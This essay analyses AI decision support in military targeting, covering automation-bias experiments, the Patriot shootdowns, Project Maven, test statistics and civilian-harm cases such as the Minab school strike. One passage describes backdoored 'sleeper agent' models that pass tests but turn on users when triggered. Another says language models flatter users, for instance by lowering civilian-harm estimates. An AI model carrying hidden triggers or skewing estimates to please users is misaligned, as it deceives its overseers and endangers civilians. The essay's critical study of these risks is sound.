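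The Pentagon's 2022 report to Congress on China's military describes a Chinese concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which a command network would use big data and AI to quickly find weak points in US forces, and commanders would then direct joint strikes against them. CSET also mentions Chinese experiments with AI decision support at the strategic and tactical levels. These are signs of intent, but they don't establish that the tools work in war or that Chinese commanders would give up the final decision.

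Stanley cites estimates that the Chinese state has invested at least $150–300 billion in the energy and computing infrastructure behind AI. That infrastructure could serve many purposes besides command. He also says US forces "excel at adoption and fielding", which weakens the argument that they are about to fall behind.

For Russia, the evidence from combat is stronger but concerns lower-level decisions. Chatham House notes that both sides in Ukraine use AI to process data and select targets. Wreckage suggests that some Russian drones choose what to hit at the end of their flight. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month. Since 2014, Russia has had a National Defence Management Centre in Moscow that gathers reports from across its armed forces. The centre could supply AI tools with data, but its existence doesn't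 show that AI shapes command decisions there.

Rivals will probably automate data processing, and many already do. This gives an armed force a good reason to automate its own, but a much weaker reason to shorten human judgement. In the 100-minute example, an enemy with equally good software also needs 46 minutes. If it cuts 30 minutes of checking, it may decide in 16 minutes but waste more missiles on decoys and hit more of its own troops. It gains only if the time saved matters more than those errors. Each side may also rush because the other does, although neither has shown that rushing helps.

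### Spending the saved time on checking

Supporters of the software reply that it need not shorten review. In the example, faster processing saves 54 minutes. If staff spent half of that on checking, they would have 67 minutes for judgement instead of 40, and the whole decision would still take only 73 minutes. CSET makes the same point about supply planning, where staff could use the time saved to react sooner or to study more alternatives.

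Commanders can use the time that automation saves to check targets more carefully or to handle more of them. Shanahan says he used to argue that automation would give analysts more time to review their work, but he is no longer sure because the pressure to do more has become so intense. A commander who wants the extra checking would have to protect time for it, for example by limiting how many targets each reviewer may receive in a shift. That would reduce the number of attacks, so the commander would have to value the checks more than the additional targets.

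Supporters also point out that people can die when decisions are slow. While staff debate whether to attack the rocket store beside the railway yard, the rockets keep landing on the river crossing. Slow, labour-intensive procedures did not prevent NATO from bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or US forces from attacking a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. That information could include signs that civilians were present.

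Sharing data faster can prevent errors even when nobody decides any faster. Air planners have often kept target lists in separate spreadsheets and slides at different headquarters. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list and another works from the previous night's copy, aircraft may attack a building that somebody has already recognised as protected. A shared, current list would prevent this, provided somebody enters the correction.

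### Speed outside targeting

If artillery units fire sooner and more often, they run out of shells sooner. CSET therefore proposes extending AI decision support to ammunition supply. Artillery units currently report their stocks and expected needs for up to 72 hours ahead, but these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Maven already contains the planned targets, so it could estimate how much ammunition each unit will need and keep a draft order ready for the commander. Other software could then plan deliveries within minutes, using methods that parcel companies already use. A supply mistake could leave a battery without shells and endanger its soldiers, but staff can often correct a misdirected delivery, and the mistake does not itself put a civilian building on a target list.

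CSET's other proposal, to speed up the 72-hour air planning cycle, is more closely tied to targeting because the cycle includes choosing and ranking targets. The software would also make it easier to add targets after the list closes 36 hours before the attacks. Reviewers would then face the same shortage of time, with less notice. For both proposals, the main obstacle is access to data, because much of it is stored in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

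The Pentagon has spread AI well beyond targeting. According to Stanley, its general platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.2 million users in May 2026, compared with more than 50,000 for Maven, which is well below the 80,000 Maven users that CSIS estimated from Palantir's growth claims. Staff have also deployed over 60,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for them, and Stanley says these can provide real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. Such a tool could shorten the 60 minutes of processing if staff use it for the clerical work of looking up legal rules, or the 40 minutes in which people are supposed to think if they use it to judge how a rule applies to a particular attack.

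## When a human and a machine decide better together

Extra time for checking helps only if the checkers can tell which of the software's outputs are wrong. In human-machine teaming, people and software divide a task so that each affects the result. Armed forces hope that the pair will make fewer mistakes than either would alone. But people can accept bad advice or reject good advice, and the pair may then do worse than the better of the two working alone.

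### What counts as a team

An artillery officer who measures a distance with a laser rangefinder is using a tool. The device performs one function on command, and the officer decides everything else. Under supervision, the machine runs the whole task unless a person steps in. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes this person as "on the loop" and also calls the arrangement supervisory control. In a team, the person and the machine each do part of the judging. For example, software finds the lorries at the warehouse, and an analyst works out whether they carry rockets.

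Sources differ on what counts as a human-machine team. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) requires only people, machines, some interaction between them and an interface, so its definition includes analysts who use Project Maven's image recognition. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, also expect the person and the software to adapt to each other as the task changes, which would exclude a recognition model that engineers update only between missions.

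A practical test of whether a human and a machine work as a team is to remove either one and see whether the results change. An officer who approves every target nomination without reading it is not part of a team, because removing the officer would not change which targets are approved.

### Whose mistakes get through

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 10 per cent of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors approves 20 wrong targets, or 2 per cent of all nominations. A reviewer who usually defers to the software and catches only 20 per cent approves 80, or 8 per cent. Testing the software alone would not reveal this fourfold difference, because the software's error rate is 10 per cent in both cases.

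Reviewers also reject some correct nominations. In the table, the careful reviewer rejects 5 per cent of the 900 correct ones, the suspicious reviewer 15 per cent and the deferential reviewer 1 per cent.

| Reviewer | Wrong nominations approved | Correct nominations rejected | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (software alone) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Careful | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Suspicious | 20 | 135 | 155 |
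| Deferential | 80 | 9 | 89 |

The suspicious reviewer catches as many errors as the careful one but makes more mistakes overall than the software alone. That count gives equal weight to attacking a bus and letting a launcher get away. If one wrong approval counts as much as ten wrong rejections, the suspicious reviewer's weighted total is 335, far lower than the deferential reviewer's 809 or the software's 1,000.

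In general, review helps if w × e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f. Here e is the software's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, f is the share of correct nominations the reviewer rejects, and w is the number of wrong rejections that are as bad as one wrong approval. With the numbers above and w at 1, review helps as long as f stays below about 8.9 per cent. If engineers cut the software's error rate to 1 per cent, f has to stay below about 0.8 per cent. A reviewer who improved the old software's results could therefore make the new software's results worse, unless commanders regard wrong attacks as much more serious than missed targets.

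A human and a machine can decide better together than either does alone only if they make different errors. If the software mistakes a timber lorry for a gun in a blurred image, an analyst looking at the same image may well do the same. An analyst who can also read an intercepted call has a better chance of noticing the mistake.

The reviewer must also know when to overrule. A reviewer who judges every nomination independently and is right 80 per cent of the time will disagree with the software on 260 nominations, 80 that the software got wrong and 180 that it got right. Overruling the software in all 260 cases leaves 200 mistakes, as many as the reviewer would make alone, while never overruling it leaves the software's 100. But if a second source leads the reviewer to overrule the software in 70 of the 80 cases where it was wrong and only 10 of the 180 where it was right, 40 mistakes remain.

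Psychologists call this skill trust calibration, which means relying on a system as much as its accuracy deserves. Automation bias is relying on a system too much. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides it into errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's output even though it is more reliable than their own judgement.

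### What experiments have found

The broadest evidence comes from civilian tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They registered their method in advance and searched three databases for studies from January 2020 to June 2023, according to the abstract on The Living Library. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of them did better alone.

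This comparison is demanding because a combination that improves on the people but falls short of the AI counts as a loss, though a commander who is not allowed to let the AI decide alone could still want it. The average also hides differences between tasks. MIT Sloan (2024) says that combinations often fell short at making decisions and showed more promise at creating something. Another MIT Sloan article adds that they did best where people alone outperformed the AI. One likely reason is that people who are better at a task than the software can more easily spot its mistakes. This is a problem for target review, because armed forces most want the software where it outperforms people.

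Averages also don't show how people perform when the AI is wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes tests that vary the quality of the AI's output and measure how well its users perform. In a healthcare case, people performed slightly better or much worse with AI, and experts often struggled to recognise its mistakes and recover from them.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied the question in a security task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, each partly hidden and shown for 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either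 extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the estimated chance of changing was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a little, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI are impressed by it but do not yet recognise its limits. The differences are modest, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. People who had got every practice round right also followed the AI less often than those who had got them all wrong (18 per cent against more than 25).

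### The West Point study

In May 2025, three years after that survey, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), they call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture.

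Across all trials, including those in which the algorithm's advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following it and the public an 18.2 per cent chance, according to the study's statistical model.

The study can't establish that military education caused the difference. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. Taking advice is sensible for someone who is guessing. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and still finds a gap, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. Knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, so the cadets' courses in AI may not explain the difference either. Public exposure to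 AI had also grown between the two surveys.

The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not help them accept good advice. This figure is questionable because the published table seems to include trials in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet, although the paper says it selected trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. With 236 cadets and five easier rounds each, 44 per cent of them with an AI adviser, there would be about 520 trials before any selection, and the table has 516. If trials with agreement were included, someone who was already right and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

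Half of the advice conditions also supplied wrong answers, so participants lost little by ignoring the algorithm. With software that is right nine times in ten, the same scepticism would lead people to reject many correct identifications. Their scepticism might also fade if the software were reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

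### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries mistook two friendly aircraft for enemy missiles and shot them down. They hit a British Tornado in late March and a US Navy F/A-18 in early April, killing three airmen, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Hawley, an army engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, notes that these were two of the system's 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in that war.

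The Patriot can fire by itself in automatic mode, which engineers adapted from Safeguard, a system meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where different kinds of objects are much easier to confuse, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for people to control each step. Hawley says the apparent success made the Army complacent, and in 1992 he tried and failed to persuade its developers to be cautious.

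After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to add a human check. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Either he didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode, or he forgot in the rush what that meant. The first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed the F/A-18.

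Investigators and scholars emphasise different causes. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* recounts that the head of the Army's air defence branch complained of a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley blames the Army more than the crews, because it had not prepared them to oversee an automatic system, and he says both crews did what it had trained them to do. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, and concludes that the soldiers were not able to question the sensor data. It adds that the coalition soon controlled the sky. Real targets were therefore rare, and a larger share of the alarms would be false.

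*Machine Failing* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, traces military accidents in four cases, including the Patriot, to the way armed forces buy and develop software. These explanations are compatible but call for different fixes. Better training might have helped the officer remember the mode, and a better-designed console could have made it obvious that "ready" now meant "fire".

Distrusting the machine as a general rule is no safer than trusting it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita contrast the Army's reliance on the Patriot with the Navy's preference for human judgement on its Aegis air-defence system. In 1988 an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to the West Point paper, the system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

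### Four ways to divide the work

In systems such as the Maven Smart System, software proposes and a person approves. This saves labour, but the poor average result for decision tasks in the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives little reason to expect more accurate decisions.

Approval can also turn into a habit. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that kept stopping with poorly explained error messages. Operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day, and one restarted the machine several times without knowing it was delivering overdoses. Approving a target is quicker than investigating it, so under time pressure the reviewer in the example drifts from catching 80 per cent of errors towards catching 20 per cent.

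However, quick approval is not always a psychological failure. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, Peter Layton attributes the reported 20-second checks of Lavender's output in Gaza partly to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues, citing *The Washington Post*, think reports of reviewers having only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, more sceptical reviewers would have changed little, because that threshold would still have allowed the same errors.

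**A person can judge first and then see the software's answer.** The two should then be less likely to make the same mistakes, because the person's first answer can't copy the software's. People who search the images themselves may also find things the software missed.

Both aircraft experiments used this order, so their results apply more directly to this design than to Maven's. Neither had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether the order helped. The drawback is that someone has to judge every case from scratch, so the software saves much less labour. When time runs short, the first judgement may become a guess. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Hurried staff may also skip the first judgement and wait for the software.

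**Software checks a person's plan for flaws.** A planner writes a course of action, and the software looks for missing evidence or a weapon that won't work in the forecast weather. The Atlantic Council describes REASON, a US intelligence research programme announced in January 2023, whose software reads analysts' reports, suggests sources they didn't use and proposes improvements to the argument.

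That describes what the programme is meant to do, with no test results. Vaccaro and colleagues' findings offer some indirect support, since human-machine combinations did better at creating things and when the person was better at the task than the machine. But their creative tasks did not include military plans, which can fail in ways that drawings and essays can't. Time pressure affects this design differently, because the plan already exists and the planner can send it before reading the criticism. A planner may also take a lack of objections as proof that the plan is sound, which would be an error of omission.

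**A trained handler works with one system for a long time.** Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, bases this model on military dog handlers, who cannot explain everything a dog does but learn to sense when it is likely to misbehave. Wood proposes involving an AI system's future handlers from its training onwards. They would see the data and the mistakes, try to trick the system into failing, decide in the field whether it is safe to use, and help technicians repair it afterwards. He argues that familiarity matters more than a detailed explanation of each output, and that a practised instinct is useful when there is no time to double-check.

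Wood supports this by comparing software to dogs, but has not tested it in an experiment. He acknowledges important differences between the two. One faulty model can run on many weapons at once, and hackers can poison its training data. Soldiers may also become too attached to their machines, as when a bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

Familiarity can also make people careless. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried the company's Autopilot in 2016 and admitted he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. War on the Rocks describes a wider tendency for people to take more risks with technology they believe is safe. Wood's best answer is that handlers would have watched the system fail many times in training. But their instincts would still be least reliable in a new environment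 or after a software update, when a hurried unit might rely on them most.

Some researchers would let the division of work change during the mission. Maathuis and Cools propose a model in which the software's authority, U, changes at the rate

0.45 × T + 0.35 × S − 0.25 × σ

where T is the person's trust in the software, S is how far the two share a picture of the situation, and σ is how uncertain the environment is. They simulated a proportionality assessment for a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city, with starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. At the start, the terms for shared understanding and uncertainty are both 0.0875 and cancel out, so the software gains authority only because the person trusts it.

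In the simulation, the software's authority rose gradually for about half an hour. Then trust collapsed, the software abruptly lost its authority, and the expected military advantage became negative. No officers took part, and the researchers chose the weights and starting values, so the result is weak evidence of how a real team would behave. It does illustrate a risk of such systems, which is that the software might hand work back to people in an emergency, when they have the least time for it.

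### Whether the remedies work

Designers often hope that explanations will help reviewers catch errors, for instance by showing that the software chose a building because of one old phone record, but a fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. CSET warns that language models can invent justifications and make users more likely to accept mistaken recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. Maathuis and Cools mention a search-and-rescue experiment in which people came to understand their robot partner better, but the team did not necessarily perform better.

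Showing reviewers the software's confidence in each nomination could help them decide where to spend their time. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 nominations have high scores and contain 16 errors, while the other 200 have low scores and contain 84. Reviewers who check only the 200 can spend five times as long on each and still see 84 of the 100 errors, though they approve the other 16 without reading them. If the scores are unreliable in a new region, they will direct reviewers away from the errors.

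In the aircraft experiments, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The paper counts this as good calibration, but the researchers varied the accuracy of the advice separately from the description, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The result shows that describing an adviser as well tested can change people's behaviour, which is helpful if the description is true but harmful if it is false.

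The case for training rests mainly on the Patriot and the West Point comparison. Hawley, quoted by Breaking Defense, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. CSET recommends examinations for people who use decision support in lethal operations and regular certification of their units. These precautions are reasonable, but CSET does not present them as the results of a trial. Horowitz and Kahn's survey suggests that a short introduction to AI could backfire, since people who knew a little were the most likely to follow its advice. A stronger test would randomly assign comparable soldiers to different courses, then measure how often they accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

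Rotation is meant to keep people alert. The general in charge of air defence described the Patriot crews' problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Shorter shifts might help, and newcomers may question habits that the regular crew no longer notices. But frequent rotation would prevent handlers from gaining the familiarity that Wood wants them to have. Neither aircraft experiment tested rotation, and the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short to show how a long shift affects attention.

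A unit could test this itself by slipping known false nominations into the queue, with a block to prevent anyone from attacking them. It could then compare the share that reviewers catch at the start and end of a shift, or before and after a rotation, to see whether the change helped. Commanders would also learn whether their reviewers catch closer to 80 per cent of errors or closer to 20.

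## Reliability in tests and in war

Planted false nominations measure how well people check the software, but armed forces also need to know how often the software goes wrong and in what circumstances. Blanchard and Bruun use the International Organization for Standardization's definition of reliability, by which a system is reliable if it functions as intended for a given time in a given environment.

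Average accuracy doesn't show how a system's performance varies with the environment. Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time in the Pentagon's data, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A detector that was right 90 per cent of the time over open desert and 30 per cent of the time over snow would also score 60 per cent if half the test images came from each. That score would understate its accuracy over desert and overstate it over snow.

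A system is predictable if people can tell beforehand when it will fail. A detector that misses every vehicle in fog is unreliable in fog but predictable, so its crew can switch it off on foggy days. A detector that misses one vehicle in a hundred, for no reason anyone can find, is much more reliable on average, but its crew can't plan around its failures. Blanchard and Bruun warn that AI often fails in ways that users can't foresee or can barely notice, sometimes until it has done serious harm.

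### How these systems fail

Recognition models do badly on scenes unlike those in their training data. The detection accuracy of the first Maven models was below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent, according to Katrina Manson's book, as cited in *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by The Intercept. Planning software has a similar weakness. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a tool whose developers reward it for following existing doctrine. It may advise badly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics, because its training data contain few examples of them.

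Software that works as designed can also give wrong results if its records are wrong. If a database still lists a building as a barracks after a school has moved in, a tool that ranks barracks will include the school. Testing the ranking method would not reveal this error, because testers normally supply correct records.

Enemies cause some failures on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half the targets because the rest are under camouflage. An enemy can also feed false signals to the sensors or corrupt the training data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models tampered with so that they behave normally in tests but act against their users when a particular trigger appears. Researchers have produced such models in experiments, and the hidden behaviour can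 survive standard safety measures. There is no public case of one in a war.

A mistake early in the targeting cycle can pass through every later stage. Suppose three checks each catch 80 per cent of wrong records. If the checks are independent, only 8 of 1,000 wrong records get past all three. If all three rely on the same database entry, the second and third find nothing that the first missed, and 200 get past. The collateral damage estimate may also depend on that entry, in which case it will omit the children in a school that is listed as a barracks.

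Language models invent content, such as the unworkable plans in the DASH-2 trial. They may also skew their answers toward what users want to hear, for instance by lowering an estimate of civilian harm that would hinder the mission. According to Military Times, the Claude model inside Maven drafts legal justifications for strikes. A lawyer has to trace each claim in such a draft to its source, in case the model invented it. Blanchard and Bruun mention a US start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions, supposedly trained on military doctrine and the law of armed conflict. They cite an article in The Intercept whose headline described the chatbot's advice as "worthless".

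### What a clean test proves

If a system fails in a share p of cases, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 per cent and 300 trials, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent, and it is even lower at higher failure rates. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

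The number of trials needed without a failure is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, so showing a rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 trials, and below 0.1 per cent about 3,000. A single failure during the test raises these numbers to about 470 and 4,700. A system that passes all 300 trials could still have a failure rate just under 1 per cent, which would mean nearly 130 failures in a campaign against 13,000 targets, such as the one in Iran.

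Developers can also get a clean run by testing enough versions of a program. If they put twenty versions through the 300 trials, and every version really fails 1 per cent of the time, about one of them will pass by luck. Anyone reading the result needs to know how many versions the developers tested.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the system will be used in the same conditions as in the test. Independent trials are hard to get even in peacetime. For example, 3,000 video frames may come from only ten flights. If errors depend mostly on each flight's weather and terrain, the evidence is closer to ten trials than to 3,000. Ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent.

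Conditions in war differ from those in tests, so the failure rate can differ too. A detector might fail in 0.1 per cent of cases in clear air and 20 per cent in smoke. In a test where 5 per cent of the scenes contain smoke, it fails about 1.1 per cent of the time. In a battle where half the scenes contain smoke, the same software fails about 10 per cent of the time. An enemy who discovers the weakness will make more smoke. Testers can report the two rates separately if they know about the weakness, but not if nobody has found it.

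Engineers also change the software during a war, and strictly speaking a changed model needs new trials. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to test decision-support systems in simulated "military ranges" that include time pressure and a risk of escalation. This would make tests more like war, though a simulated enemy uses only the tricks its designers thought of.

### Legal reviews and independent testers

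Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States, which never ratified the protocol, reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers reviewing an autonomous drone need the test results because they must know what it tends to hit to judge whether a crew could use it lawfully.

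Decision support is harder to classify. A program that fires nothing is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, and few people would want lawyers to review every headquarters spreadsheet. But a platform that nominates targets affects whom an army attacks, so it looks like part of a method of warfare. For this reason, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call for the Pentagon to make legal reviews of AI decision support mandatory. They also want more testing before a Pentagon team finishes the standard framework that Congress has ordered for assessing AI models.

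A review would be most useful if it covered how staff use the software as well as the code. For example, lawyers could ask whether the screen shows the age of each record and whether an officer can approve a target without opening its file. They would have to ask again after a major update.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees how the armed services test major systems and reports to Congress. The cuts reduced its staff from 94 people to about 45, on the grounds that some of its functions were redundant. The services still run their own tests, but fewer people outside them can now check whether those tests resemble combat. No public evidence links the cuts to a particular failure.

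### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and Woodcock and Dorsey give similar figures. Military Times reports at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials, and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports more than 170. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (2026) cites Iranian state media as reporting 168 dead children, but 168 is probably the total death toll.

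The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the same compound. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall was built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media. According to Military Times, sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school.

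Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that no single decision caused the strike. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Staff worked with outdated intelligence and relied too much on AI tools. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection units, and they never reviewed the site. UN investigators said in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the attack a war crime.

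The Pentagon has not published its report, so the public has only anonymous officials' descriptions of it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* attributes much the same findings to Bloomberg News. Parts of the two articles are almost identical, so they probably draw on the same interviews and don't confirm each other. According to The Straits Times, Hegseth's advisers planned in October to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. A House bill would require the Pentagon to submit it to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. That deadline would have little effect while the Pentagon calls the investigation ongoing, although officials say it has been nearly complete for months.

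AI could have contributed to the strike in several ways. Software might have proposed the compound as a target or moved an old entry written by people into the plan for the first day. Staff might have checked less carefully because they trusted the platform, or because it let commanders schedule more targets than anyone could examine.

There is little evidence that software proposed the target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who think the compound was probably on a list that the military had compiled over decades. They blame analysts who missed public information about the school and changes in satellite images. Officials also told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment in which the site was on an "AI-generated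 target list" without adequate human supervision. Both accounts could be true if Maven built the day's list partly from entries that people had made years earlier.

The explanation that staff checked carelessly has better support, because it comes from officials who took part in the investigation and spoke months after the first press accounts. But the published accounts of "over-reliance" on AI don't specify which tool staff trusted, what it showed them or which check they skipped. Proof that Maven had processed the target would be weak evidence that it contributed to the error, because Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), and so was probably involved in most of the correct ones too.

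If the missiles were given the school's coordinates, as the reported findings imply, they worked as intended, and no test of their guidance would have exposed the mistake, but an audit of the target list might have. The statistics of trials without failures suit such an audit much better than they suit drone flights, because auditors can draw entries at random from a fixed list. If they compared 300 entries with current images and public records and found no errors, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that less than 1 per cent of the list was wrong. They would find the school only if it was in the sample, so a commander would still want a quick check of every entry for schools and hospitals.

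### A car near Barisha

AI's role is clearer in an attack near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and had most of their surveillance focused there. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars that draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack.

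The attack killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat. He later told NPR that they were driving him home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

The software had correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the error was treating it as a threat, a choice the commander might never have faced without the detection. The same detection could have saved the raiders' lives if the car had carried fighters. Better recall gives people more objects to judge, and it reduces harm only if they judge them well.

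### Somalia before and after Maven

In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, published by The Intercept on 18 November 2026, Shabibi also compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival. According to Manson, the US military introduced Maven's image recognition at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The analysis covers the two years before that month and the two years after, using Airwars' records of alleged US strikes. Airwars compiles these records from military statements, news reports, social media and internal documents obtained by journalists (The Intercept, 2020).

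| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

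The change in the share of harmful strikes may be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap this large would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

The death counts are uncertain too. The two periods together include at least 104 deaths, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. The lower figure covers only incidents that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars graded the reporting as fair, so Shabibi's analysis seems to use weaker reports as well, unless Airwars has since revised its records.

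US forces, which apply a stricter standard, had confirmed only five deaths. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* gives a recent example. US Africa Command confirmed carrying out strikes near Jamaame in November 2025, but found too little evidence to link them to the reported deaths of 10 to 12 civilians. It did not say whether it had interviewed witnesses.

Looser rules are the main rival explanation. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Before that, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, adds that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors. The War Horse notes that the Obama administration had already widened the grounds for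 strikes in 2016. Three sets of rules therefore applied during the two years before Maven, and the last stayed in force after Maven arrived.

Comparing the months between March and December 2017 with the period after Maven would hold the main rule change constant, but it would leave even fewer strikes to count. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports on a study of 884 air operations in four countries that also linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and the amount of harm commanders may accept. That study used Airwars' data as well, so it isn't independent of the Somalia figures.

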